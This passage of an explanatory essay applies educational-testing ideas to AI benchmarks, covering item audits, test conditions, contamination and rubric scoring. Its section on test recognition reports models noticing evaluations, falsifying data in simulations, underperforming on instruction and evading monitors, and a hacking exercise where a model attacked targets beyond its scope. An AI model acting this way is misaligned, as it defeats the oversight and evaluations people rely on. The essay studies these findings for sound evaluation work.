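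All these theories come from human testing and treat mistakes as random, an assumption Jo and Wilson consider wrong for language models. A model's mistakes shift systematically with the wording of the question, the surrounding conversation and the settings. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, often by the same few writers, so adding more questions in the same style does not cancel the effect of the wording. Jo and Wilson suggest asking each question in several wordings and including the effect of wording in the analysis.

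One study applied four measurement theories to seven small open-weight models and eight tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and on sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because those questions were easier. The choice of skills also affected the scores. With a simple list of skills, poor film recommendations lowered the models' scores for social reasoning. Those scores rose markedly when the analysis accounted for the world knowledge that recommending films also requires, although the models' answers were the same.

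Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators report what a higher score means, which skills the items require, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether their conclusions still hold under another plausible theory. The law firm could use the card to see whether the claim that a model is "better at legal reasoning" depends on an assumption the firm has no reason to accept. The card would not establish which theory is correct.

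### Ranking without measuring

Many engineers would reply that a benchmark needs no theory as long as it picks the better model. The stable rankings of the ImageNet era support this view. Moritz Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that popular models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, that engineers often used for trying out designs first.

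Hardt does not extend this defence to current language-model benchmarks. One reason is that some models have trained on more test-like material than others. Zhang (2026) reports that across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 on Kendall's τ. This measure is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.52 means that two benchmarks disagree on the order of about one pair in four. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) found strong disagreement even between benchmarks of similar tasks.

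The remedy is to give every model the same additional training on material relevant to the task before testing it, after which the rankings agree better. But Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) point out in the conference version of *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that the result shows what a model can achieve after adaptation, and that direct testing remains useful for judging a model as it is. A law firm should therefore use results from after the additional training if it plans to train a model on its own files, and direct testing if it will use the model unchanged.

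Hardt's other reason is that current benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, and the benchmark averages their places. A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join the ranking. They finish below both A and B on the tasks A won, but between B and A on the task B won. A's average worsens to 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

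Averaging the raw scores would prevent this reversal, but it counts a point on every task equally, which is already a decision about what matters. In MMLU, for example, 78% of the questions are outside STEM, so the total mostly reflects those subjects whether or not a user cares about them. When a benchmark combines several tasks, its weights define a construct, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. Ranking without a construct therefore works best for a single task and models with comparable preparation.

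Even a stable ranking leaves out most of what a user needs to know about quality. Model A might rank first for legal summaries because it writes the clearest prose, while model B keeps more of the exceptions that a law firm's lawyers depend on. The gap between them might be too small to notice in daily work. Every model on the list might also omit an exception in one summary out of ten, in which case the firm should not rely on any of them without checking the summaries.

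## Choosing and checking the test questions

Once evaluators have defined a quality, they need to find questions that measure it. Educational test makers plan, write, review, pilot and revise their questions, as NCES does for NAEP. Makers of AI benchmarks often skip the planning and piloting, and errors in some widely used benchmarks have gone uncorrected for years.

### Planning the mix of questions

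A content blueprint sets out how many items a test should have on each topic and at each level of skill. The OECD's plan for PISA 2022 gave about a quarter of the points to each of four areas of mathematics: quantity, space and shape, change and relationships, and uncertainty and data. The law firm's blueprint might call for 60 commercial, 30 employment and 10 tax judgments, in proportion to its caseload, so that the average score would reflect the firm's work.

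Many benchmark makers instead take questions that already exist, from exam papers, websites or older benchmarks. Statisticians call this convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Contestants may not use calculators, so the writers choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper. A model could do well on AIME and still go wrong on the same mathematics with awkward numbers, such as compound interest of 7.38% on a loan of $41,265. Easy numbers are fine for the competition, but they introduce bias when someone treats the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning in general.

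Copying can also introduce errors into borrowed questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found MMLU questions that depend on an earlier question in the original exam, and others that lost their correct option when someone cut the number of options from five to four. ThaiExam, a benchmark built from Thai school and professional exams, has a question about the number of nouns in a passage. The right answer is seven, but the software that converted the scanned page into text misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, so none of the options is correct.

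Commissioning new questions avoids these problems and lets the test makers control the mix of questions, but it costs far more, especially when only a few specialists can write questions that are hard enough.

### What expert review misses

Reviewers of educational tests check that each question is clearly worded and has one defensible answer, and that the answer key is right. Few people can do this for questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Epoch AI had expert mathematicians review every problem in FrontierMath, then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch published a corrected version the following month, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

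The human reviews probably missed so much because solving one of these problems from scratch can take a researcher days. Reading the writer's solution is quicker, but the reviewer can easily accept a mistake in it. A model that solves the problem independently may reach a different answer and reveal the mistake. However, this kind of review only works once models can solve much of the test. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 three months after the corrections.

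### Reading the item statistics

A pilot can expose errors that reviewers miss. Test makers use the pupils' answers to calculate two figures for each item. The first is the share of correct answers, which shows how hard the item is. The second is the correlation between success on the item and the score on all the other items, which shows how well the item discriminates between stronger and weaker pupils. This correlation lies between −1 and 1 and should be positive, because pupils who do well on the rest of the test should do better on this item too.

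The invented example below has six models and three items. For item 2, the table also gives each model's answer.

| | Score on the other items | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | right | wrong (21%) | right |
| Model B | 92% | right | wrong (21%) | wrong |
| Model C | 88% | right | wrong (21%) | wrong |
| Model D | 70% | right | right (20%) | wrong |
| Model E | 60% | wrong | right (20%) | wrong |
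| Model F | 52% | wrong | right (20%) | wrong |
| **Share correct** | | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| **Correlation with the other items** | | 0.87 | −0.94 | 0.51 |

Item 3 is the hardest, but it isn't suspicious, since only the strongest model solved it. Item 2 has an ordinary share of correct answers but a strongly negative correlation. The question is how much a price rises in total if it goes up by 10% in each of two years, and the key gives 20%. The three strongest models all correctly answered 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). The writer of the question added the percentages instead of compounding them.

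The models' answers help to identify the fault. When strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, as here, the key is probably wrong. If their answers were scattered, the question might be ambiguous. If they had written "20 per cent" and the scoring software accepted only "20%", the software would need repair, but the question and key would be fine.

### The GSM8K audit

Benchmark makers rarely run a pilot before release, but results from published models can serve the same purpose afterwards. Truong, Tu and colleagues used the answers of 90 models to 997 GSM8K questions, taken from HELM, a public leaderboard. They reasoned that if a model's total score sums up its ability, models that solve one sound item should be at least as likely as others to solve any other sound item, so no two sound items should be negatively correlated. They averaged each item's correlations with all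 the others and sent the items with the lowest averages to an expert first. They also tried two related statistics, including each item's correlation with the total score, which is the statistic used in the table above.

To check the method, they used an earlier revision of GSM8K in which other researchers had marked 88 of the 997 questions (8.8%) as ambiguous or having wrong answer keys. With each of the three statistics, they found these questions faster than with older methods, including one that looks for questions that models answer differently, but they still missed some. The expert also found 16 faulty questions that the earlier researchers had missed, and many of GSM8K's wrong keys contained the same mistake as item 2.

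The share of faulty items depends on what counts as a fault. It is about 5% according to the paper's introduction and 8.8% according to the labels, but neither figure includes errors by the scoring software. When Truong and colleagues included those errors in a check of the first 100 questions, they found about 30 faulty ones, roughly 28 of them due to the scoring software. One question asks for the cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question have two decimals.

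DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, rose from third-lowest place to second after the revision. The paper gives no scores with these ranks. The other models' scores may have been so close together that a few points moved DeepSeek-R1 past most of them, or the faulty questions may have lowered its score much more than theirs.

Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. The method is therefore a good way to decide what to review first, but it doesn't justify deleting items automatically. A sound item can have negative correlations if it requires a different ability from the rest of the test.

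### Finding wrong keys in seven benchmarks

Land and Bikel (2026) applied item response theory to the same problem in a larger audit, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks test factual knowledge and mathematics, and the other four test whether a model can pick the better of several responses to a request. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted two curves relating a model's ability to its chance of matching the answer key. One curve rises towards certainty as ability increases, and the other falls towards zero. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, as happened on item 2.

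The falling curve fitted better for 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items the method did not flag. Leaving aside questions of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong answer key.

Human review of 20,000 items was impractical, so these percentages rest on the judgment of GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key. The method detects items where strong models disagree with the key, and a strong model then decided which was right, so a mistake common to strong models would count as a correctly detected error in the key. Leaving GPT-5.4's own answers out of the analysis hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this doesn't rule out mistakes it shares with the other models.

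A sound question can also produce a falling curve. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions, although Land and Bikel treated that benchmark's expert-written answer keys as correct. Weak models seem to have guessed on these questions, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option.

Many of the confirmed errors came from how the benchmarks were assembled. Some makers had copied GSM8K questions into newer benchmarks, including those with wrong answer keys. Others had labelled responses by a mechanical rule. One benchmark's preferred answer about business etiquette in Japan includes the claim that women are expected to lead meetings.

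### Why errors matter more near the ceiling

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and its answer key is wrong for 15 of them (3%). A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly loses about 200 marks, at most 15 of them because of errors in the key. A perfect model scores 97%, and all 15 marks it loses are due to those errors.

A less able model can then beat it. If a second model gets five of the 485 questions with correct keys wrong but matches ten of the wrong keys, it scores 490 out of 500, or 98%. It might match the wrong keys because it has seen them in training (contamination), or because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. Near the top of a saturated benchmark, a higher score can therefore indicate a worse model.

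Land and Bikel found a possible case among reward models, which developers use in training to score other models' responses. On the flagged preference items, most reward models agreed with the answer key 38% of the time. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on one of these benchmarks, agreed 78% of the time. Its training data may have overlapped with the test, or its developers may have tuned it towards the benchmark, but its answers alone can't show which.

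When a model takes the lead on a test where scores are near the maximum, evaluators can check the result by rescoring without the suspect questions. If the lead shrinks or disappears, it is not evidence of greater ability.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI responded to saturation with much harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts wrote questions and submitted them for testing against leading models. A question went on to expert review only if the models failed to answer it correctly. About 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 such questions, and the final set has 2,500. Scale AI reports that the makers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find by web search and replaced some of them from a reserve.

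OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% when allowed to use tools.

The questions also contained many errors. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts checked all 2,500 questions, with help from models that attempted each one eight times. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs corrected only the written explanations, which don't affect scores, so far fewer than 1,143 questions had a faulty question or answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items with a faulty question or answer. If the whole gain came from those items, they made up between 18% and 33% of the test. A perfect model that never gave the wrong answers in the key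 would then score between 67% and 82% on the original questions, so 74.2% may be much closer to the ceiling than it looks.

Repairing a flawed question, rather than removing it, preserves the test's mix of topics. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, the natural sciences, biomedicine and computing, where experts can settle the answer. They usually left doubtful questions from other subjects in the uncertain group, so dropping that group would tilt the exam towards science and mathematics. Educational test makers avoid such a shift by replacing each rejected question with another from the same cell of the blueprint.

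The exam's makers have since released a refined version, HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge, and models get one attempt without tools. In October 2026, the same organisation's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. We can't tell from this score and the earlier 74.2% whether HLE-Diamond is harder, because the questions, model and conditions all differ. But a score of 68% already leaves limited room for stronger models to score higher.

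### What selection against models does to a test

A question with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard question, because good models fail both. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. The models solve 80% of the sound questions and give the keyed answer to 2% of the faulty ones. If the test makers keep only the questions the models fail, they keep 190 sound questions and 49 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. With stronger models that solve 95% of the sound questions, about 48 sound questions would remain alongside the 49 faulty ones. Using better models for selection therefore leaves a larger share of faulty questions, which makes the human review that follows more important.

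Selection also changes what the score means. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design", since the makers had removed the questions that models could answer. The test therefore measured performance on expert questions that a particular group of models had failed at a particular time, which gave extra weight to those models' weaknesses. o1 might have solved most questions in an ordinary graduate exam, so its score of 8% did not mean that it knew 8% of what experts know.

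This makes comparisons with other models unfair. Suppose two equally good models each solve 60 of 100 candidate questions, with 45 in common. If the makers discard every question the first model solves, it scores zero on the remaining 40, while the second model solves 15 of them, or 37.5%. A new model could likewise outscore the models used for selection just by having different weaknesses. This may explain part of the rise from 8% to 74.2%, although a rise of that size must also reflect real progress.

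A model used for selection may still score above zero on the finished test, because it can miss a question during selection and solve it on a second run. Very small gains above the starting score are therefore weak evidence of progress. Test makers can reduce the bias by using several models from different developers to select questions, and by keeping a random sample of the questions the models solved. The sample would show how the models do on the topic as a whole.

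Questions that are easy for people can also separate strong models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions, for example asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models solved 96% to 98% of the questions on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related versions of a question, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. But 73% of all wrong answers came from questions that require reading a picture, so the differences between models may reflect their ability to read pictures more than their general reliability. A blueprint with separate scores for text and pictures would help distinguish the two.

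### Piloting questions for models that don't exist yet

A school pilot works because next year's pupils will be much like this year's, but a benchmark for leading models has to separate models that are stronger than any its makers can use in a pilot. If every current model fails a new item, scores on that item don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. The item may be an excellent test of next year's models, it may be too hard for those too, or its key may be wrong, and the pilot results would be the same in all three cases. Land and Bikel had to exclude 27 items that every generative model had answered differently from the key, and they checked these by hand.

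Even when a few models solve an item, their answers give little evidence about whether its key is correct. When Land and Bikel's method used all 114 models, 98% of the 100 items it ranked as most suspicious had wrong keys. The figure was 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. For a very hard item, nearly all the useful evidence comes from the few strongest models, however many weaker ones are included. The strongest models also tend to have similar training data and designs, so they may fail on the same items. Truong, Tu and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is easy for school mathematics but impossible for questions that only two or three models can attempt.

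One way to avoid this problem is to predict an item's difficulty without giving it to anyone. In their 2026 roadmap, Truong and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual difficulty for reading questions given to American pupils in grades 3 to 8, which means the predictions account for about 59% of the variation in difficulty. Nobody has yet tested the approach on multi-step reasoning or open-ended work. On MMLU, the wording features Paquin and Jain examined were almost no help in predicting difficulty.

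Another option is to have a model imitate the missing test-takers. This has worked well for pupils on a reading test, where test versions built from simulated answers agreed closely with versions written by experts (a correlation of 0.93). For students learning to program, the correlation between simulated and real ability was only about 0.36, partly because models trained mostly on correct code are poor at making beginners' mistakes. Imitating a test-taker stronger than the model is harder still, since the model would have to produce solutions it can't find.

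Test makers can partly check the items by giving today's best model more time, more attempts and better tools than the test will allow. If the model solves an item, the answer key is probably right and a somewhat stronger model could probably solve the item during the test. If it doesn't, a second expert needs to solve the item without seeing the first expert's solution. Test makers can't compute the item statistics until new models are available, and Truong, Tu and colleagues advise adding new models to the analysis every three months.

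## Fixing what is tested and under what conditions

Even a sound question can give misleading results if test-takers answer it under different conditions. A pupil with a calculator and two hours will usually outscore an equally able one with a pencil and forty minutes. Educational testing prevents this with standardised administration, in which the invigilator reads out the same instructions, gives everyone the same time, allows only the listed aids and keeps the papers sealed until the start.

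For a language model, these rules become the following:

| In the exam hall | For a language model |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The prompt, including any worked examples and standing instructions that come before the question |
| Time | Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it answers, and any limit on time or cost |
| Aids | Tools, such as a calculator, web search or a computer on which to run programs |
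| Security | Keeping the items out of training data, and their answers out of reach of a web search during the test |
| A single sitting | The number of attempts, and the rule for turning them into one result |
| No counterpart | The harness, which is the software that gives the model its tasks, runs its tools and stores its notes |

### The configured system

These conditions can change a score by more than the usual gap between leading models. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the benchmark's makers measured GPT-6 Astra at 63% with their standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*).

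Reasoning effort is hard to standardise because the same setting can mean different things for different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning at medium effort is much shorter than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same setting. Limits on cost or the amount of text are easier to compare. More effort doesn't always help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 first reported that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at maximum effort. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to high effort, a lower setting.

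A single sentence in the instructions can also change the results a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which an internet connection seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

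A score describes one version of a model run with a particular prompt, effort setting, set of tools, harness and number of attempts. "Astra scores 63%" is incomplete without these details, just as "water boils at 90 °C" is incomplete without the altitude, which is about 3,000 metres.

Sometimes the system being tested includes a second model. Anthropic's safety filter flagged some of the prompts that evaluators sent to Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these prompts instead, and that the coding app recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. Suppose the filter flags 5 of 100 prompts, Fable 5 solves 90 of the other 95, and Opus 4.8 solves 4 of the 5. The score is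 90% if refusals count as failures, 94.7% if the evaluator leaves out the flagged prompts, and 94% if Opus 4.8 answers them, as it does for customers who use the app.

Identical test conditions are not always fair. A blind pupil needs an exam in braille, and a harness built around one company's model may handicap another's. Evaluators can give every model the same harness, which shows how the models compare under those conditions, or let each developer supply its own, which compares the best systems the developers can build. Both approaches are legitimate, but a table that mixes their results is hard to interpret.

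### What a report must state

Another evaluator can repeat a test only if the report gives:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and whether customers can use that version
- the full prompt, including standing instructions and examples
- the effort setting and any limits on time, text or cost
- the tools, and whether the model could reach the internet
- the harness and its version
- the number of attempts, how they became one score, and whether anyone chose the settings after seeing the results
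- how refusals, crashes and answers from other models counted
- the version of the test, the number of items and the method of grading, including the instructions to a model judge if there was one.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows what happens without these details. Forlini found that in little more than a day, OpenAI published three different scores for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, on FrontierMath Tier 4. They were 87.8%, 78% and then 83%, or 36, 32 and 34 of the 41 problems. Astra solved 40, so its lead went from four problems to eight and then to six. Astra's published rate of hallucination (making up false statements) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates, and that most scores vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run.

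Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini quotes, note that the system card doesn't even give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, a reader can't calculate a standard error. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggests that developers who revise a score should state what changed in the test. When OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores nineteen days after the launch, it said it had run the earlier tests with the wrong configuration.

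### How many attempts count

Suppose a system succeeds at a task 90% of the time, independently at each try. In three tries, it succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³) and all three times 72.9% of the time (0.9³). The right figure depends on the user:

- A programmer who can test three drafts and keep one that works needs the 99.9%.
- Someone who asks once and uses the answer needs the 90%.
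- An office that runs the task unattended on three days, and can't afford a failure on any of them, needs the 72.9%.

The first figure applies only if somebody can recognise a correct answer. A user who can't, and picks one of the three at random, will be right 90% of the time, the same as with a single try. If correct answers always match, it helps to take the answer that at least two tries agree on, because two or more tries succeed 97.2% of the time.

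To calculate these figures, evaluators have to run every item several times and count how often the system solves it. An average score for the whole benchmark is not enough, because systems that all average 90% can differ in how reliably they solve each item.

When scores are close to 100%, repeated attempts can reveal large differences between scores that look alike. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email to take control of a model that reads it. OpenAI reports that the share of these attacks its models withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attacks were independent, a system that faced 100 of them would withstand them all about 2% of the time at the old rate and 81% of the time at the new one. Real attackers learn from their failures, so OpenAI also runs tests in which an attacker adapts over several turns. When the attacker is allowed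 n attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

### Contamination and preparation

Test security raises the separate problem of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included the test items or their answers. Preparation means that the model trained on other tasks of the same type. In the law firm's test, a model is contaminated if it trained on the test judgments together with their published summaries, and prepared if it trained on thousands of other judgments and summaries.

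The two have different effects on new material, as these invented scores show:

| | Original test | New judgments, same task | Same skill, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with neither advantage | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Contaminated model | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Prepared model | 90% | 90% | 75% |

The contaminated model's 90% is not an accurate measure even of how well it summarises judgments, whereas the prepared model's 90% is. The firm would benefit from the preparation, and the prepared model's score is misleading only if someone treats it as a measure of general legal reasoning. The last column (for example, answering a client's email about a ruling) is better evidence of that.

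As with the newer version of ExploitBench, a lower score on new items may also mean that they are harder. Evaluators can allow for this by testing a model whose training ended before the original test came out. If that model drops by 5 points on the new items and the suspect model drops by 20, about 15 points of its drop remain unexplained. Rewritten copies of test items make it harder to classify an item as seen or unseen, since a model that trained on them has seen the problem but not its exact wording.

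Keeping items private reduces contamination but can't rule it out. An evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send the items to the developer's computers and trust the developer not to train on them.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Fresh items reveal contamination, but they don't correct for unequal preparation. The method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* deals with this by preparing every model for the test in the same way. For each benchmark, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt:

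1. divided the examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set
2. fine-tuned a copy of every model on the training set, meaning that they trained it further on those examples, for five passes at each of three learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model)
3. kept the version of each model that did best on the validation set
4. scored that version on the test set and ranked the models.

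The researchers fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the resulting rankings with those of the unchanged models. Fine-tuning raised the average agreement between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, so they disagreed on about one pair of models in eight instead of one in four. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks it rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so differences in preparation probably caused much of their earlier disagreement.

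The gain may be smaller for today's leading models. The study's largest model had 14 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the smallest, and after fine-tuning, the models' overall rank rose with the compute used to pretrain them. Benchmarks agree more easily when much of the ranking consists of large models beating small ones. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because of fine-tuning anomalies, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, so the results leave out some tasks on which the method worked badly.

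Zhang and colleagues don't intend the method to replace direct testing, because it measures a model's potential, while people use the product as it is. A company that has trained its model on thousands of legal summaries sells a better summariser, and fine-tuning every rival on summaries would hide that advantage from a law firm choosing between them. Unequal preparation biases a comparison of which model learns best or has the most general ability, but not a comparison of which product to buy today.

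The method also can't always be used, because some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models and many newer benchmarks have no training set. Fine-tuning doesn't remove contamination either, since a model that has memorised the test items may still remember them afterwards.

### Coaching, practice and leaked questions

Examiners have long faced similar problems with people. Coaching a pupil for an exam resembles preparing a model for a test. A tutor can teach algebra, which helps well beyond the exam, or how to eliminate unlikely options, which mostly helps in the exam. Examiners can't give all pupils the same schooling before a test, but evaluators can give all models the same fine-tuning, at least when the developers allow it.

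Practice effects carry over less well from people to models. People tend to do better when they retake a test, partly because they remember it. Repetition alone doesn't improve a model's score if its memory is cleared between runs. But Truong and colleagues point out in their 2026 roadmap that a model's performance can still change in response to what it sees during the test. If a harness shows the model why its first attempt failed, the second attempt isn't independent of the first, and the calculation with 0.9³ no longer applies.

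Leaked questions do more damage in tests of models than in exams for people. Examiners limit item exposure, or how often a question appears, because candidates pass on what they remember. A candidate may tell a few friends, but if a test appears on the web, the next models from every developer may train on it, and every copy of those models will have the same advantage. The leak can also distort comparisons between an old test and its replacement if both contain the exposed items.

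### When models recognise a test

People taking an exam know they are being tested. This does little harm when the test measures the best they can do, since they have every reason to try. It matters more when the test is meant to show how they normally behave. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit during a driving test may speed when alone on an empty road.

Many safety tests of language models are meant to measure how a model normally behaves, but models increasingly recognise these tests. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task *metagaming*, after players who choose moves using knowledge from outside the game. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at a very high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's figure rose to 50.6% at maximum effort, so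 the rate depends on the configuration. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests, according to the November 2026 system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A model's good behaviour in a test it has recognised is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that such low rates are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days. OpenAI suggests in its system card that tests in which a model reasons about its grading should be treated much like contaminated ones. In October 2025, Anthropic had already withheld the full results of one set of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 had recognised all three scenarios (quoted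 in Willison, 2025).

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, since a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may act carelessly. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, and AISI couldn't tell how much this explained the attacks. But AISI noted that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model's belief that it is in a test is therefore no reason to dismiss what it does there. Anthropic has raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change its August 2026 Risk Report attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

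In tests of ability, it matters less whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, as long as it tries its best. But Astra can deliberately underperform when instructed to, and evade monitors designed to catch it. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks them than it would be if the monitors were reliable.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and Sol produce the next step in a simulated workspace. Another model, asked to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned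 a test, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better result.

This check misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning. Anthropic suspected that Claude Haiku 4.5 often did this. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appeared to differ between tests and real use in most cases, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

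## Scoring how good an answer is

After fixing the test conditions, evaluators still have to turn each answer into a score. Four rules are common, and they can disagree about the same piece of work. Suppose the law firm is scoring a model's summary of an appeal judgment:

| Rule | What the grader does | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Checks whether the last line gives the right outcome, such as "appeal dismissed" | Quick, cheap and identical for every model | Ignores the rest of the summary |
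| Rubric points | Awards points for each item on a list, such as stating the court's order | Shows what the summary got right and wrong | Points for minor things can make up for a serious fault |
| Pairwise preference | Reads two summaries and picks the better one | Covers qualities that nobody wrote down | Doesn't show whether either summary is good enough |
| Acceptance | Decides whether the firm could use the summary in place of a lawyer's | Closest to the firm's real decision | Costs the most, and treats a near miss like a disaster |

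Exact match works well when a question has one right answer and few ways of writing it. Automated tests of a program work similarly, since the program either passes or fails. Exact match can reject a good answer over a detail, as the GSM8K software did with "$7.00". It also checks only the answer, so once nearly every model answers correctly, evaluators have to grade the work itself.

### Adding up points

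Examiners mark essays in two main ways. In analytic marking, they give separate marks for qualities such as argument, organisation and grammar, and add them up. In holistic marking, they give the whole essay one mark by choosing the level whose description fits it best. Rubrics for language models are usually analytic but use many more, smaller criteria, and a second model often decides whether the answer meets each one.

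Small criteria are easier to apply. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models plan English lessons, and it uses pass-or-fail criteria instead of rating scales to get clearer judgments from both people and model judges. But test makers may write criteria for whatever is easy to check. Edgell and colleagues similarly argue that ASAP and PERSUADE, two collections of pupils' essays used to develop automatic markers, measure surface features and miss the quality of the argument.

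Adding the points also loses information. Suppose a user tells a model about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria:

- tells the user to call an ambulance (5 points)
- asks about other symptoms (3 points)
- uses plain language (2 points).

Test designers call scoring compensatory when points on one criterion can make up for failure on another. For example, one answer to a user with a medical emergency says only to call an ambulance, and says it in stiff medical jargon. Another asks about other symptoms in plain language but never mentions an ambulance. Both score 5 out of 10, although only the first might save the user's life.

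Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing a score for each criterion or by making some criteria compulsory. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) uses levels instead of a sum, and an answer reaches a level only if it also meets the requirements of all lower levels. PhysicianBench, one of the medical benchmarks in *InclusionMed* (2026), counts a case as solved only if the model passes every checkpoint.

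All-or-nothing scoring is harsh when there are many criteria. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently, would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects with thousands of source files, Claude Fable 5 at one point met the highest share of criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The share of criteria met is more useful to someone who will finish the work by hand, while someone who wants to send it straight to a client should get more from the share of tasks that meet every criterion.

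### HealthBench

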